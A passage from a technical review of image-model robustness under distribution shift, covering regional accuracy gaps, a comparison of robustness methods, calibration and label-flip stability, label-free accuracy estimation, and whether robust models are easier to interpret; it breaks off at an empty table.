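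Yajnik and colleagues also applied 11 kinds of alteration, such as noise, blur and changes of stain. Average AUC across the range of strengths was about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur and geometric changes, 0.6 to 0.75 for stain and colour, and only 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression. The test searches for the alteration that most increases each model's loss, which may explain why some averages fell below 0.5, worse than guessing. This makes it closer to an adversarial attack than to a poor scan, so the noise results are weak evidence of everyday reliability.

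PathoROB is a benchmark that uses real differences between hospitals, with slides from 34 medical centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes it as testing whether images that a model gives similar features share the same kind of tissue or merely come from the same centre. A model can therefore score badly before anyone trains a classifier on it.

### Gaps between world regions

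A model's average accuracy across countries can hide large differences between them. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), a system that Facebook used to recognise objects was about 60% accurate in some countries and about 90% in others. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reports that many models also do better on photographs from richer households.

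More accurate models have not closed the accuracy gap between regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) tested nearly 100 models, including CLIP, on household objects from two collections, Dollar Street and GeoDE. Accuracy was 7 to 20 percentage points higher in Europe than in Africa. This gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the least accurate ones, and on GeoDE neither larger training sets nor larger networks reduced it.

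The gap between regions can widen even when newer models are more accurate in every region. If accuracy rises from 40% to 75% in Europe and from 35% to 59% in Africa, the gap grows from 5 points to 16. Some of the gap on Dollar Street may come from its labels, which for certain classes describe what an object is used for instead of what it is.

*GeoDE* (2023) tested whether such differences could be due to chance. It randomly divided each object's images into six groups 500 times to see how much CLIP's accuracy would vary if region made no difference. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region fell outside the expected 95% range. With six regions per object, chance alone would produce perhaps ten such objects, so most of the differences are probably real. In a further test, this was still true of 21 objects.

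### Comparing the methods

The table combines these results with those on each method from earlier sections. "Target" means the domain where the developer will use the model.

| Method family | Data needed beyond labelled training images | Shifts with documented gains | Known failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General augmentation | None | Corruptions like those in training; new hospitals | Unfamiliar corruptions | Low |
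| Targeted augmentation | Knowledge of what varies, sometimes object outlines | New cameras and hospitals | Randomising a useful feature | Design work |
| Feature alignment (DANN, CORAL) | Unlabelled target images | Digits, product photographs, some changes of style | Changed class proportions; no gain on WILDS images | Extra tuning |
| Self-training | Unlabelled target images | New hospitals, later satellite images | Confident, systematic mistakes | Repeated training |
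| Test-time adaptation | Images that arrive in use | Noise, blur and similar corruptions | Collapse in long use; unbalanced batches | Computation during use |
| Self-supervised pretraining on the task's images | Many unlabelled images, preferably from the target | New hospitals, later satellite images | New cameras; wealth estimates | A long training run |
| Large pretrained models | None, if a model is available | Sketches, paintings, upside-down photographs | Bias in the fine-tuning data; subjects rare on the web | More computation in use |
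| Debiasing (Group DRO, DFR) | Labels for the spurious feature | Known spurious features | Features the network never learned | Minutes for DFR, full training for Group DRO |
| IRM | Several labelled domains | Colored MNIST, with test labels for tuning | Choosing α without target labels | Extra tuning |

Much of the evidence for these rankings is old. DomainBed (2020) and WILDS 2.0 (2021) did not include CLIP or the later DINO models. The 2025 study of combined shifts still applied the specialised methods to a ResNet-18. EarthShift and the tissue benchmark tested recent pretrained models, but they compared models with one another rather than methods for making a model robust.

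A developer choosing today between methods such as Noisy Student and a fine-tuned DINOv3 therefore has to compare them directly on labelled images from the target domain. With 400 independent images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gain as large as SwAV's on Camelyon17, but far too small to separate the leading methods in DomainBed.

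## Can a robust model's confidence be trusted under shift?

A model that keeps most of its accuracy in a new hospital can still mislead its users if its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it chooses, is wrong. Besides being accurate, a reliable model must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is correct, and stable, meaning that harmless changes to an image do not change its answer.

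If a model makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence and 700 are correct, its calibration gap is 20 points, and a doctor who accepts the predictions unchecked will get 300 mistakes instead of the expected 100. Calibration alone isn't enough. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can be calibrated by giving every input the same base rate. If 70% of tissue patches are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and stable, but it misses every tumour. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. A model that is right on 80% of images both before and after compression may make its mistakes on different images each time, so up to 40% of its answers could change.

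### Measuring and correcting confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_j (|B_j|/n) · |acc(B_j) − conf(B_j)|,

where |B_j| is the number of predictions in bin j, acc(B_j) the share of them that are correct and conf(B_j) their average confidence. If the model above makes another 1,000 predictions with 60% confidence and 600 are correct, that bin has no gap, and the ECE is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 points. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

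Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It divides all the class scores z by one number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T).

Setting T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and setting it below 1 raises it. The same class still gets the highest score, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled images, which normally come from the reference distribution.

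Suppose a two-class model gives 90% confidence to predictions that are right 80% of the time on reference images. Its two scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Lowering the confidence to 80% requires a difference of ln 4, or about 1.4, so the scores are divided by a temperature T of about 1.6. If only 70% of such predictions are right after a shift, the corrected confidence is still 80%, which is 10 percentage points too high, because T was calculated only from the reference images.

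### From overconfidence to underconfidence

According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time, such as ResNets, were systematically overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that newer models, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors and that their calibration held up better under shift. This suggested that the problem might shrink as models improved.

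Hekler and colleagues tested that idea on three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older designs, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than the vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4 points against 3.8). The newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. Temperature scaling, fitted on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points.

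Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Correcting underconfidence beforehand can therefore make calibration under shift worse. If a model has 80% confidence in predictions that are right 90% of the time, a temperature of about 0.63 raises its confidence to 90%. If shift then lowers accuracy to 80%, the corrected confidence is 10 points too high, whereas the original would have been right.

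The real models behaved this way. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two highest severities of ImageNet-C. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on the harder ImageNet-A. Even after temperature scaling, the newer models had a lower ECE under shift than the older ones.

Their advantage may not carry over to specialised images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older designs on photographs of skin lesions, and found that every model's calibration error rose along with its classification error under corruption. They therefore attribute the good results on ImageNet more to extensive pretraining on similar images than to architecture.

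### CLIP and DINO models

Zero-shot CLIP is fairly well calibrated on many ordinary datasets. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4 points and an average accuracy of 74.3% over ten of them. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the ECE was 9.1 points, about twice the average. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* that fine-tuning can undo this calibration, particularly for classes that were not in the fine-tuning data. They compare the original and fine-tuned models' class scores on each image and use the difference to rescale the confidence. They report better calibration across 11 datasets and five fine-tuning methods, including under domain shift. Test-time adaptation can also harm calibration, since entropy minimisation is designed to raise confidence.

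*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) measured how well DINOv2's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the AUC, which here is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.86 for the four groups of corruptions in ImageNet-C, 0.83 on ImageNet-R and 0.73 on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A, the wrong answer therefore has the higher confidence in about a quarter of such pairs. If the AUC is good, a hospital could use confidence to decide which images a doctor should check first. But a good AUC doesn't show that the confidences are calibrated, since halving all of them would leave the AUC unchanged and make the probabilities badly wrong.

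Lehmann and colleagues measured calibration directly, using 16 frozen networks with linear classifiers on satellite and aerial images. Some networks were pretrained on such images and others on ordinary photographs, and each group included a DINOv3 model. On the two datasets where every network received the same colour images, both groups had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 2 points in clear conditions. Under simulated cloud at severity level 3, it rose to 25 points for the general networks and 44 for the specialised ones. These are group averages, so they don't isolate the effect of DINOv3's training method.

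Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was only 15%, yet the models were still overconfident. When cloud hides the ground completely, no model could answer correctly, but a reliable one would have low confidence. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several classifiers corrected the problem. A classifier based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model with its own estimate of uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it in clear conditions. Passing low-confidence images to a person didn't solve the problem either, because the models were confident in many wrong answers. Developers could easily have missed these problems, since none of the 152 papers on geospatial models that Lehmann and colleagues reviewed reported a measure of calibration.

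### Do harmless changes alter the answer?

Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, introduced DeepBench, a tool that tests stability without labels. A user describes where the model will work, and a language model (GPT-4o) selects suitable alterations from a fixed list, such as rain for driving or clouds for satellite images. DeepBench applies them at several strengths and computes the label-flip probability,

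FP(x) = (1/K) Σ_k 1[f(c(x, θ_k)) ≠ f(x)],

where c(x, θ_k) is the k-th altered copy of image x and 1[…] is 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 20 altered copies get a different answer from the original, FP is 15%.

The table compares CLIP with two other models trained on image-text pairs, SigLIP and ALIGN, all without fine-tuning. It gives each model's flip rate and error under alteration as multiples of CLIP's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than CLIP on that measure.

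| Images | ALIGN, flips | SigLIP, flips | ALIGN, error | SigLIP, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Food | 2.03 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2.21 |
| Industrial objects | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Medical scans | 1.73 | 2.47 | 2.64 | 3.42 |
| Facial expressions | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Satellite and aerial | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 1.77 |

CLIP was the most stable model except on driving images, where ALIGN and SigLIP changed their answers less often but made more errors than CLIP. This can happen because the flip rate counts every changed answer equally, whether the change introduces an error, corrects one, or replaces one wrong answer with another. The medical task was easier than it sounds because the models only had to name the type of scan, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram.

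CLIP's lead over SigLIP may be partly due to model size, because the CLIP model was a ViT-L/14 and the SigLIP model was a smaller B/16. Among CLIP models, the ViT-B/16 had 18 to 40% more flips than a ViT-L/14 on food, satellite and medical images, but 25% fewer on driving images.

### How far do the features move?

A classifier's answer can change only if its features, also called its embedding, change. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the embeddings of four CLIP and two DINOv2 models change under nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness. For each image, they computed the embeddings of the original and of copies edited at several strengths, rescaled them to length 1, and found the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. A radius of 0 means the edits did not change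 the embedding, and 1 is the maximum.

For JPEG compression of ImageNet photographs, the average radius was 0.038 for a DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same design. DINOv2 was also more stable under changes of brightness and contrast. CLIP was more stable under defocus blur, with a radius of 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2, so neither way of pretraining was more stable in general. Liu and colleagues call the models generally non-robust, but these movements are fairly small. Any two embeddings inside a ball of radius 0.146 have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

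The effect on accuracy varied a lot between edits. The CLIP column is for zero-shot classification with a ViT-L/14, and the DINOv2 column is for a linear classifier on the largest DINOv2 model.

| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, food photographs | DINOv2, food photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
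| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |

DINOv2 lost less accuracy in every row of the table. But it also had a much larger network and a classifier trained on labelled images from each dataset, so the table doesn't show that pretraining without text makes a model more stable.

Liu and colleagues also reduced how far the embeddings moved. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs to give each photograph and its compressed copy similar embeddings. A second term in the loss kept the embeddings of unedited images close to the original model's, to prevent all the embeddings from collapsing to one point. Accuracy on unedited images hardly changed.

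However, stable embeddings don't guarantee stable answers. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP to judge whether 2,000 road scenes were hazardous. The hazard score was the image's similarity to the best-matching hazardous description, such as "a cyclist in the lane", minus its similarity to the best-matching safe one. As long as the same two descriptions match best, an alteration changes the score by

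(z′ − z)·(g_h − g_n),

where z and z′ are the image's embeddings before and after, and g_h and g_n are the embeddings of the hazardous and safe descriptions. A large movement at right angles to g_h − g_n has no effect, while a small one along it can change the verdict.

The rank correlation between movement and change in score was 0.71 for JPEG compression but only 0.27 when a mask covered part of the image. Motion blur changed 24.2% of the verdicts, mostly from hazardous to safe, while masking changed 17.8%, mostly from safe to hazardous. Braking unnecessarily and failing to brake pose different dangers, so a single flip rate isn't enough for this task. Richards had no hazard labels, so the study measures changes in verdict, not errors.

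Lehmann and colleagues found a similar mismatch with satellite images. When the images were corrupted, the specialised networks' features changed less than the general networks' features, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A network can therefore seem stable because its features don't reflect a change that should have lowered its confidence.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

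If a model's confidence were calibrated on the new images, its average would equal the model's accuracy, which could then be measured without labels. Confidence often isn't calibrated on new images, so one alternative uses a threshold. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 held-out reference images. The developer picks the confidence level that exactly 800 of those images exceed, say 65%. If 620 of 1,000 images from the new hospital exceed 65%, the estimated accuracy there is 62%.

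This works even if the confidence values are all too high, as long as wrong answers above the threshold are as common as right answers below it. Accuracy equals the share of images above the threshold, minus the wrong answers above it, plus the right answers below it. The developer chose the threshold so that the wrong answers above it and the right answers below it cancel out on the reference images. If the shift adds confident mistakes, they no longer cancel out and the estimate is too high.

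How much confidence falls also depends on the type of shift. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared a ResNet-50's confidence on corrupted images with its confidence on subtypes absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. It adjusted the severity of the corruptions so that both shifts reduced accuracy equally. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 points on the unseen subtypes. An accuracy estimate based on confidence that works well for blur and noise would therefore probably miss part of the drop on new subtypes, though the comparison doesn't test such estimates directly.

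Developers can also estimate accuracy on shifted images from how often models agree. Whenever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the images, their average error is at least 10%. To get an estimate rather than a minimum, developers can use a linear relationship that Baek and colleagues found between two networks' agreement on reference images and their agreement on shifted ones. Accuracy tends to follow nearly the same line, so developers can fit the line to the agreement of many pairs of networks, then use it to convert a model's accuracy on reference images into an estimate of its accuracy on shifted ones. The estimate is unreliable when accuracy doesn't follow a line.

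The flip rate, the share of answers that change when images are altered, can serve the same purpose for artificial alterations. In *Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues extended DeepBench to five models and found a correlation of about −0.90 between flip rate and accuracy across models, domains and alterations. They consider the flip rate a reliable substitute for accuracy when labels are missing. But a strong correlation is unsurprising when the alterations range from mild to severe, because severe ones both change answers and cause mistakes. Accuracy can't fall by more than the flip rate, because only a changed answer can turn from right to wrong. However, the flip rate doesn't count mistakes that the model already makes on the unaltered images. Liu and colleagues similarly predicted accuracy from the spread of the embeddings,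 but they needed labelled images to fit the relationship.

All these estimates fail in the earlier example of cats indoors and dogs outdoors. Suppose two networks both use the background rule and give every answer 90% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated on the reference images. After the reversal, half the photographs are still indoors and the confidence is still 90%. The networks still agree on every image, and the flip rate is as good as before because compressing a photograph changes neither its background nor their answers. But accuracy has fallen from 90% to 10%. Labeling 20 of the new photographs would almost certainly reveal the failure, since the networks would get about 2 right instead of 18.

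## Does robustness make a model's decisions easier to explain?

A model can be easy to explain without being robust. A classifier that labels every indoor animal "cat" fails badly when the backgrounds change, but its decisions are easy to explain because it relies on the background. Robustness also doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to explain, because it depends only on the model's answers. Two networks that give the same answer to every image are equally robust, even if one uses a few recognisable features and the other uses thousands of entangled ones. If robust models are easier to explain in practice, the training that made them robust must also have changed how they compute their answers.

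### How researchers test an explanation

The most common explanation of an image classifier's decision is an attribution map, which marks how much each pixel or region contributed. The simplest kind, the saliency map, is the gradient ∂f/∂x, where f is the score of the predicted class. A pixel gets a high value if a small change in it would change the score a lot. Integrated gradients, another method, adds up the gradients on a straight path from a baseline image x_b, often plain black, to the real one:

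(x − x_b) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x_b + t(x − x_b))/∂x dt.

The values add up to the difference in score between the two images. Grad-CAM instead weights the activations of a convolutional layer by gradients and combines them. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the score changes.

A map that highlights the animal looks right to a person, but it would be false for the classifier that relies on the background. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) call a map plausible if it convinces a human observer and faithful if the pixels it marks are the ones that matter to the model. Researchers can check plausibility by looking at the map or comparing it with an outline of the object, but checking faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

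A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest attribution first, for instance 5% at a time, and replaces them with the average colour. If accuracy falls faster than when pixels are removed at random, the attribution map highlights pixels that matter to the model. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels back first, so a good map makes accuracy rise quickly. Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check in 2018, which replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned.

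An explanation can also be unstable when the model is perfectly stable. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, studied models whose predictions stay exactly the same under certain transformations, such as moving the image sideways. A faithful map should then move with the image. They measure this by

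(1/|G|) Σ_g cos[e(g·x), g·e(x)],

where G is the set of transformations, e(x) the map for image x and cos the cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the map always moves correctly. In one of their examples, a classifier gave a picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after the transformation, but a popular attribution method produced clearly different maps. Making a model's answers stable therefore doesn't make every explanation of them stable.

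### Gradients that look like the object

The strongest evidence for a link between robustness and explainability comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. Networks trained this way tend to have sharper saliency maps, with more of the attribution on the object.

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, describe how Etmann and colleagues related this effect to robustness by measuring how closely the gradient aligns with the image itself. For a linear classifier with score w·x, the gradient is w for every image, and the smallest change that can alter the answer has length

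|w·x| / ‖w‖.

The same expression measures the alignment between gradient and image. Take an image with two pixels, valued 3 and 4. If a linear classifier has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, its gradient is proportional to the image and its decision boundary is 5 units away. With weights of 1 and 0, the gradient marks only the first pixel and the boundary is 3 units away. For neural networks, Etmann and colleagues could prove only a loose bound. Alignment is also a weak standard for an explanation, because a gradient that resembles an entire photograph of a cat on a sofa doesn't show whether the model relied on the cat or the sofa.

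*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) offers a geometric explanation. A decision boundary separates images that the network labels differently. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient shows which changes to an image lead most directly to a different label. A typical neural network is linear only within small regions of the space of images. The gradient at an image describes only the region around it, so it may not be perpendicular to a nearby decision boundary.

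The gradient is a better guide if it changes slowly. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary, n the vector perpendicular to the boundary there, and g(x) the saliency map. If g changes by at most λ per unit of distance between x and x′, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ·‖x − x′‖.

With λ = 0.1 and a boundary 2 units away, for example, the map differs from the perpendicular by at most 0.2. Adversarial training tends to make gradients change more slowly, which tightens this bound. In ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the average distance between the saliency map and the gradient at the nearest boundary the researchers could find was 8.48 after ordinary training and 0.41 after one form of adversarial training. Some of that reduction could come from smaller gradients, since a robust network's scores respond less to changes in the pixels.

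Wang and colleagues tested whether the maps also improved, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs with a box drawn around the object. Adversarial training raised the share of attribution inside the box from 47% to 60% for saliency maps and from 50% to 65% for integrated gradients. Neither method improved on a second measure, the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attribution.

Changing the explanation method can help too. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a black pixel no attribution however much it matters, so a black dog may hardly appear on the map. Wang and colleagues instead chose as the baseline the nearest image they could find that the network labels differently. This raised the share of attribution inside the box to 54% for the ordinary network and 74% for the robust one.

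However, comparing a map with a box around the object measures the map's plausibility. If a network used the background, a map concentrated on the animal would score well even though it was wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others are too large. Their analysis also leaves out Grad-CAM and perturbation methods.

### More faithful, or only better looking?

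*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), described the idea that robust networks are easier for people to understand as a still unconfirmed hypothesis. Confirming it has been difficult because the tests of faithfulness disagree. Nielsen and colleagues ranked six attribution methods on 5,000 small photographs. The table shows the methods' ranks for an ordinary ResNet-18, where 1 is the best.

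| Attribution method | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times image | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Saliency map | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Integrated gradients was best at deletion and worst at insertion, while Grad-CAM was the reverse. Nielsen and colleagues blame the replaced pixels, which produce images unlike any the network trained on. Both tests therefore create a distribution shift, which is especially a problem when comparing robust models with ordinary ones. A network that copes well with missing patches will keep its accuracy for longer during deletion, so its maps will look less faithful even if they are equally faithful.

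EvalAttAI, the test that Nielsen and colleagues propose, removes nothing. It adds a faint copy of the map a to the image, repeatedly:

x_(s+1) = x_s + 0.1·a.

A faster fall in accuracy is supposed to indicate a more faithful map. But changing the input by a small step εa, where a is the map, changes the class score by about ε·a·∂f/∂x. For a map of a given size, this change is largest when a points along the gradient. The saliency map is the gradient, so it has a built-in advantage. The test also favours networks that are easily misled by small changes, and these networks are the opposite of adversarially robust.

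Nielsen and colleagues used EvalAttAI to compare the ordinary network with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, which represents each weight by a probability distribution. On one set of ordinary photographs and three sets of medical images, they found that the robust networks were not generally more explainable, although the Bayesian network did consistently better with saliency maps. Training on noisy images is a form of augmentation, so this is some evidence that robustness from augmentation doesn't reliably improve explanations, though the networks were small and the test has the weaknesses described above.

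For adversarially trained networks, the answer also depends on the explanation method. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) reports that they did better than ordinary networks with gradient-based maps, but not with Grad-CAM and related methods. With perturbation methods on ImageNet, the ordinary networks did better. These results fit the narrow claim that adversarial training makes gradients more informative. If it had made the decisions themselves simpler, the advantage should have appeared with more than one family of methods.

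That claim gives little reason to expect clearer maps from models made robust to distribution shift. The geometric explanation applies only when gradients change slowly around each image, and adaptation and web-scale pretraining aren't designed to produce such gradients. CLIP and DANN, for example, failed almost completely under the adversarial attacks described earlier.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

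Attribution maps concern single decisions, but researchers can also test whether people understand the parts of a network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) studied individual units, mostly output channels of a layer, in nine models. The oldest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others were DenseNet-201, a wide ResNet-50, an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a ViT-B, and CLIP versions of the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B. Comparing the ordinary, adversarially trained and CLIP ResNet-50s shows most directly whether robust training helps.

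Each trial worked as follows:

1. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly.
2. Two new photographs appeared between them, one that strongly activated the unit and one that didn't.
3. The participant chose the photograph that activated the unit more, and rated their confidence.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At least 63 people completed trials for each model, and 30 people saw each of its 84 randomly chosen units. Depending on the condition, the example images were either photographs from ImageNet or images generated by repeatedly changing pixels to increase the unit's activation.

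With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the ViT did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy or more human-like decisions did not have more predictable units. CLIP's training made later layers easier to understand and earlier ones harder. Generated images were significantly more useful for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, though still much less useful than photographs. This improvement fits the evidence on saliency maps, which also depend on gradients.

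The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The two test photographs were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for the ordinary and CLIP ResNet-50s with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply, and with generated examples it was close to guessing. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly but often couldn't predict its response to others.

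### Features spread over several units

Single units may be the wrong parts to study. If one unit computes "cat plus car" and another computes "cat minus car", neither has a clear meaning, but half their sum responds only to cats and half their difference only to cars. Networks may also store more features than they have units by letting features share units, an idea called superposition. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes features lie in single units. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because people did better than chance, though that result doesn't rule out other arrangements.

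Sparse autoencoders try to recover the shared features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) calls them the dominant remedy for units that respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

z = ReLU(Ax + b), x̂ = Dz + c,

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In early versions, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣz. The second term keeps most entries at zero, but it also weakens some useful features, so newer versions often drop it and keep only the k largest entries.

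Researchers measure whether an entry has a single meaning with a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that most strongly activate the entry resemble one another. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses this score as its main measure of interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) checked the score against human judgements in a study with 1,000 questions. When the scores of two entries differed by less than 0.1, people agreed with the score 55.7% of the time, barely better than chance. When they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, people agreed 93.5% of the time. Entries with a score of 0.9 responded to images such as close-ups of koalas.

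The score is a good measure of how alike a feature's top images look. But a feature with very similar top images could still behave unpredictably on other images, which is also the weakness of the easy version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) adds that vision researchers lack complex images with known concepts for checking such features.

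A readable feature may also have no effect on the answer. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore requires explanations to be understandable, testable in controlled experiments, and usable for making precise changes to the model's behaviour. For a "sofa" feature, a researcher could set its entry to zero and see whether the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". This experiment could expose a spurious feature in either a robust or an ordinary model. The existence of readable features doesn't show that robust models have more of them.

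### What marks out robust CLIP models

Internal features can also help to explain why one model is more robust than another. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) examined 39 models. They compared 16 robust zero-shot CLIP encoders with fine-tuned versions, networks trained on ImageNet labels, and the non-robust CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet images and captions.

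In many of the robust models, a few entries of the final feature vector were far larger than the rest. The researchers measured this by kurtosis,

(1/d) Σᵢ [(hᵢ − μ)/σ]⁴,

averaged over images, where h is the vector of d features and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries. Entries that follow a bell curve give a value of about 3. If one entry out of 512 is 1 and the others are 0, the value is about 510. It was well above 3 in many robust models and close to 3 in the non-robust ones. It also fell during fine-tuning, and when Crabbé and colleagues averaged the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned models in different proportions, it closely followed effective robustness.

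High kurtosis could therefore be a useful sign of robustness that can be measured without shifted images. But it probably doesn't cause robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large, varied pretraining data produces both. They also measured robustness with ImageNet as the only reference, and note that CLIP's advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues added a reference from other data. So the large entries may reflect the kind of data a model was trained on more than a general ability to withstand shift.

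Crabbé and colleagues next tested which of 1,197 labelled concepts, such as "street" or "knitted", each important direction in the feature space could detect. Robust CLIP models encoded more concepts than networks trained on labels, but so did some non-robust CLIP models, so encoding more concepts doesn't show that a model is robust. The researchers attribute the larger number to training with text. Most of the zero-shot models averaged more than 10 concepts per direction, which makes the directions hard to interpret. That count may exaggerate the problem, because some concepts are nearly the same. In one model, the three concepts that the most important direction detected best included both "moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game".

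None of this explains individual decisions. A doctor who learns that a model's features have high kurtosis knows something about its training, but not why it labelled a particular scan as a tumour. A model can be robust on average and still use a chest tube as evidence in one patient's X-ray. Crabbé and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which CLIP's saliency maps tended to highlight the background, so robustness on the ImageNet family of tests doesn't show that a model is using the object.

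### Do models look and fail as people do?

A model that used the same evidence as people might be easier to explain to them. Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the image regions that networks and people use to recognize objects. They found that more accurate ImageNet networks relied on regions less like the ones people use.

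Errors give another comparison. On LAION-C, even models that outperformed people made rather different mistakes. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, asked whether such differences depend on how hard the images are for people. They used an existing set of images from 16 categories, with human answers, and compared 31 models across 14 types of distortion. To put blur, noise and other distortions on one scale, they computed

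Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / s,

where each logit is that of one participant's accuracy, and s is the standard deviation on undistorted images. The undistorted mean was 2.14, an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. A distortion that lowered the mean logit to 1.10, or about 75% accuracy, would therefore have a Δ of about −3.7.

The distortions fell into four groups by difficulty. Xu and colleagues excluded the hardest, where people could only guess, and compared models with people on the two middle groups. They combined error consistency, which measures whether a model and a person fail on the same images, with a measure of whether they give the same wrong answer when both fail. They then divided the result by the agreement between people.

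| Distortion | More human-like errors | Less human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
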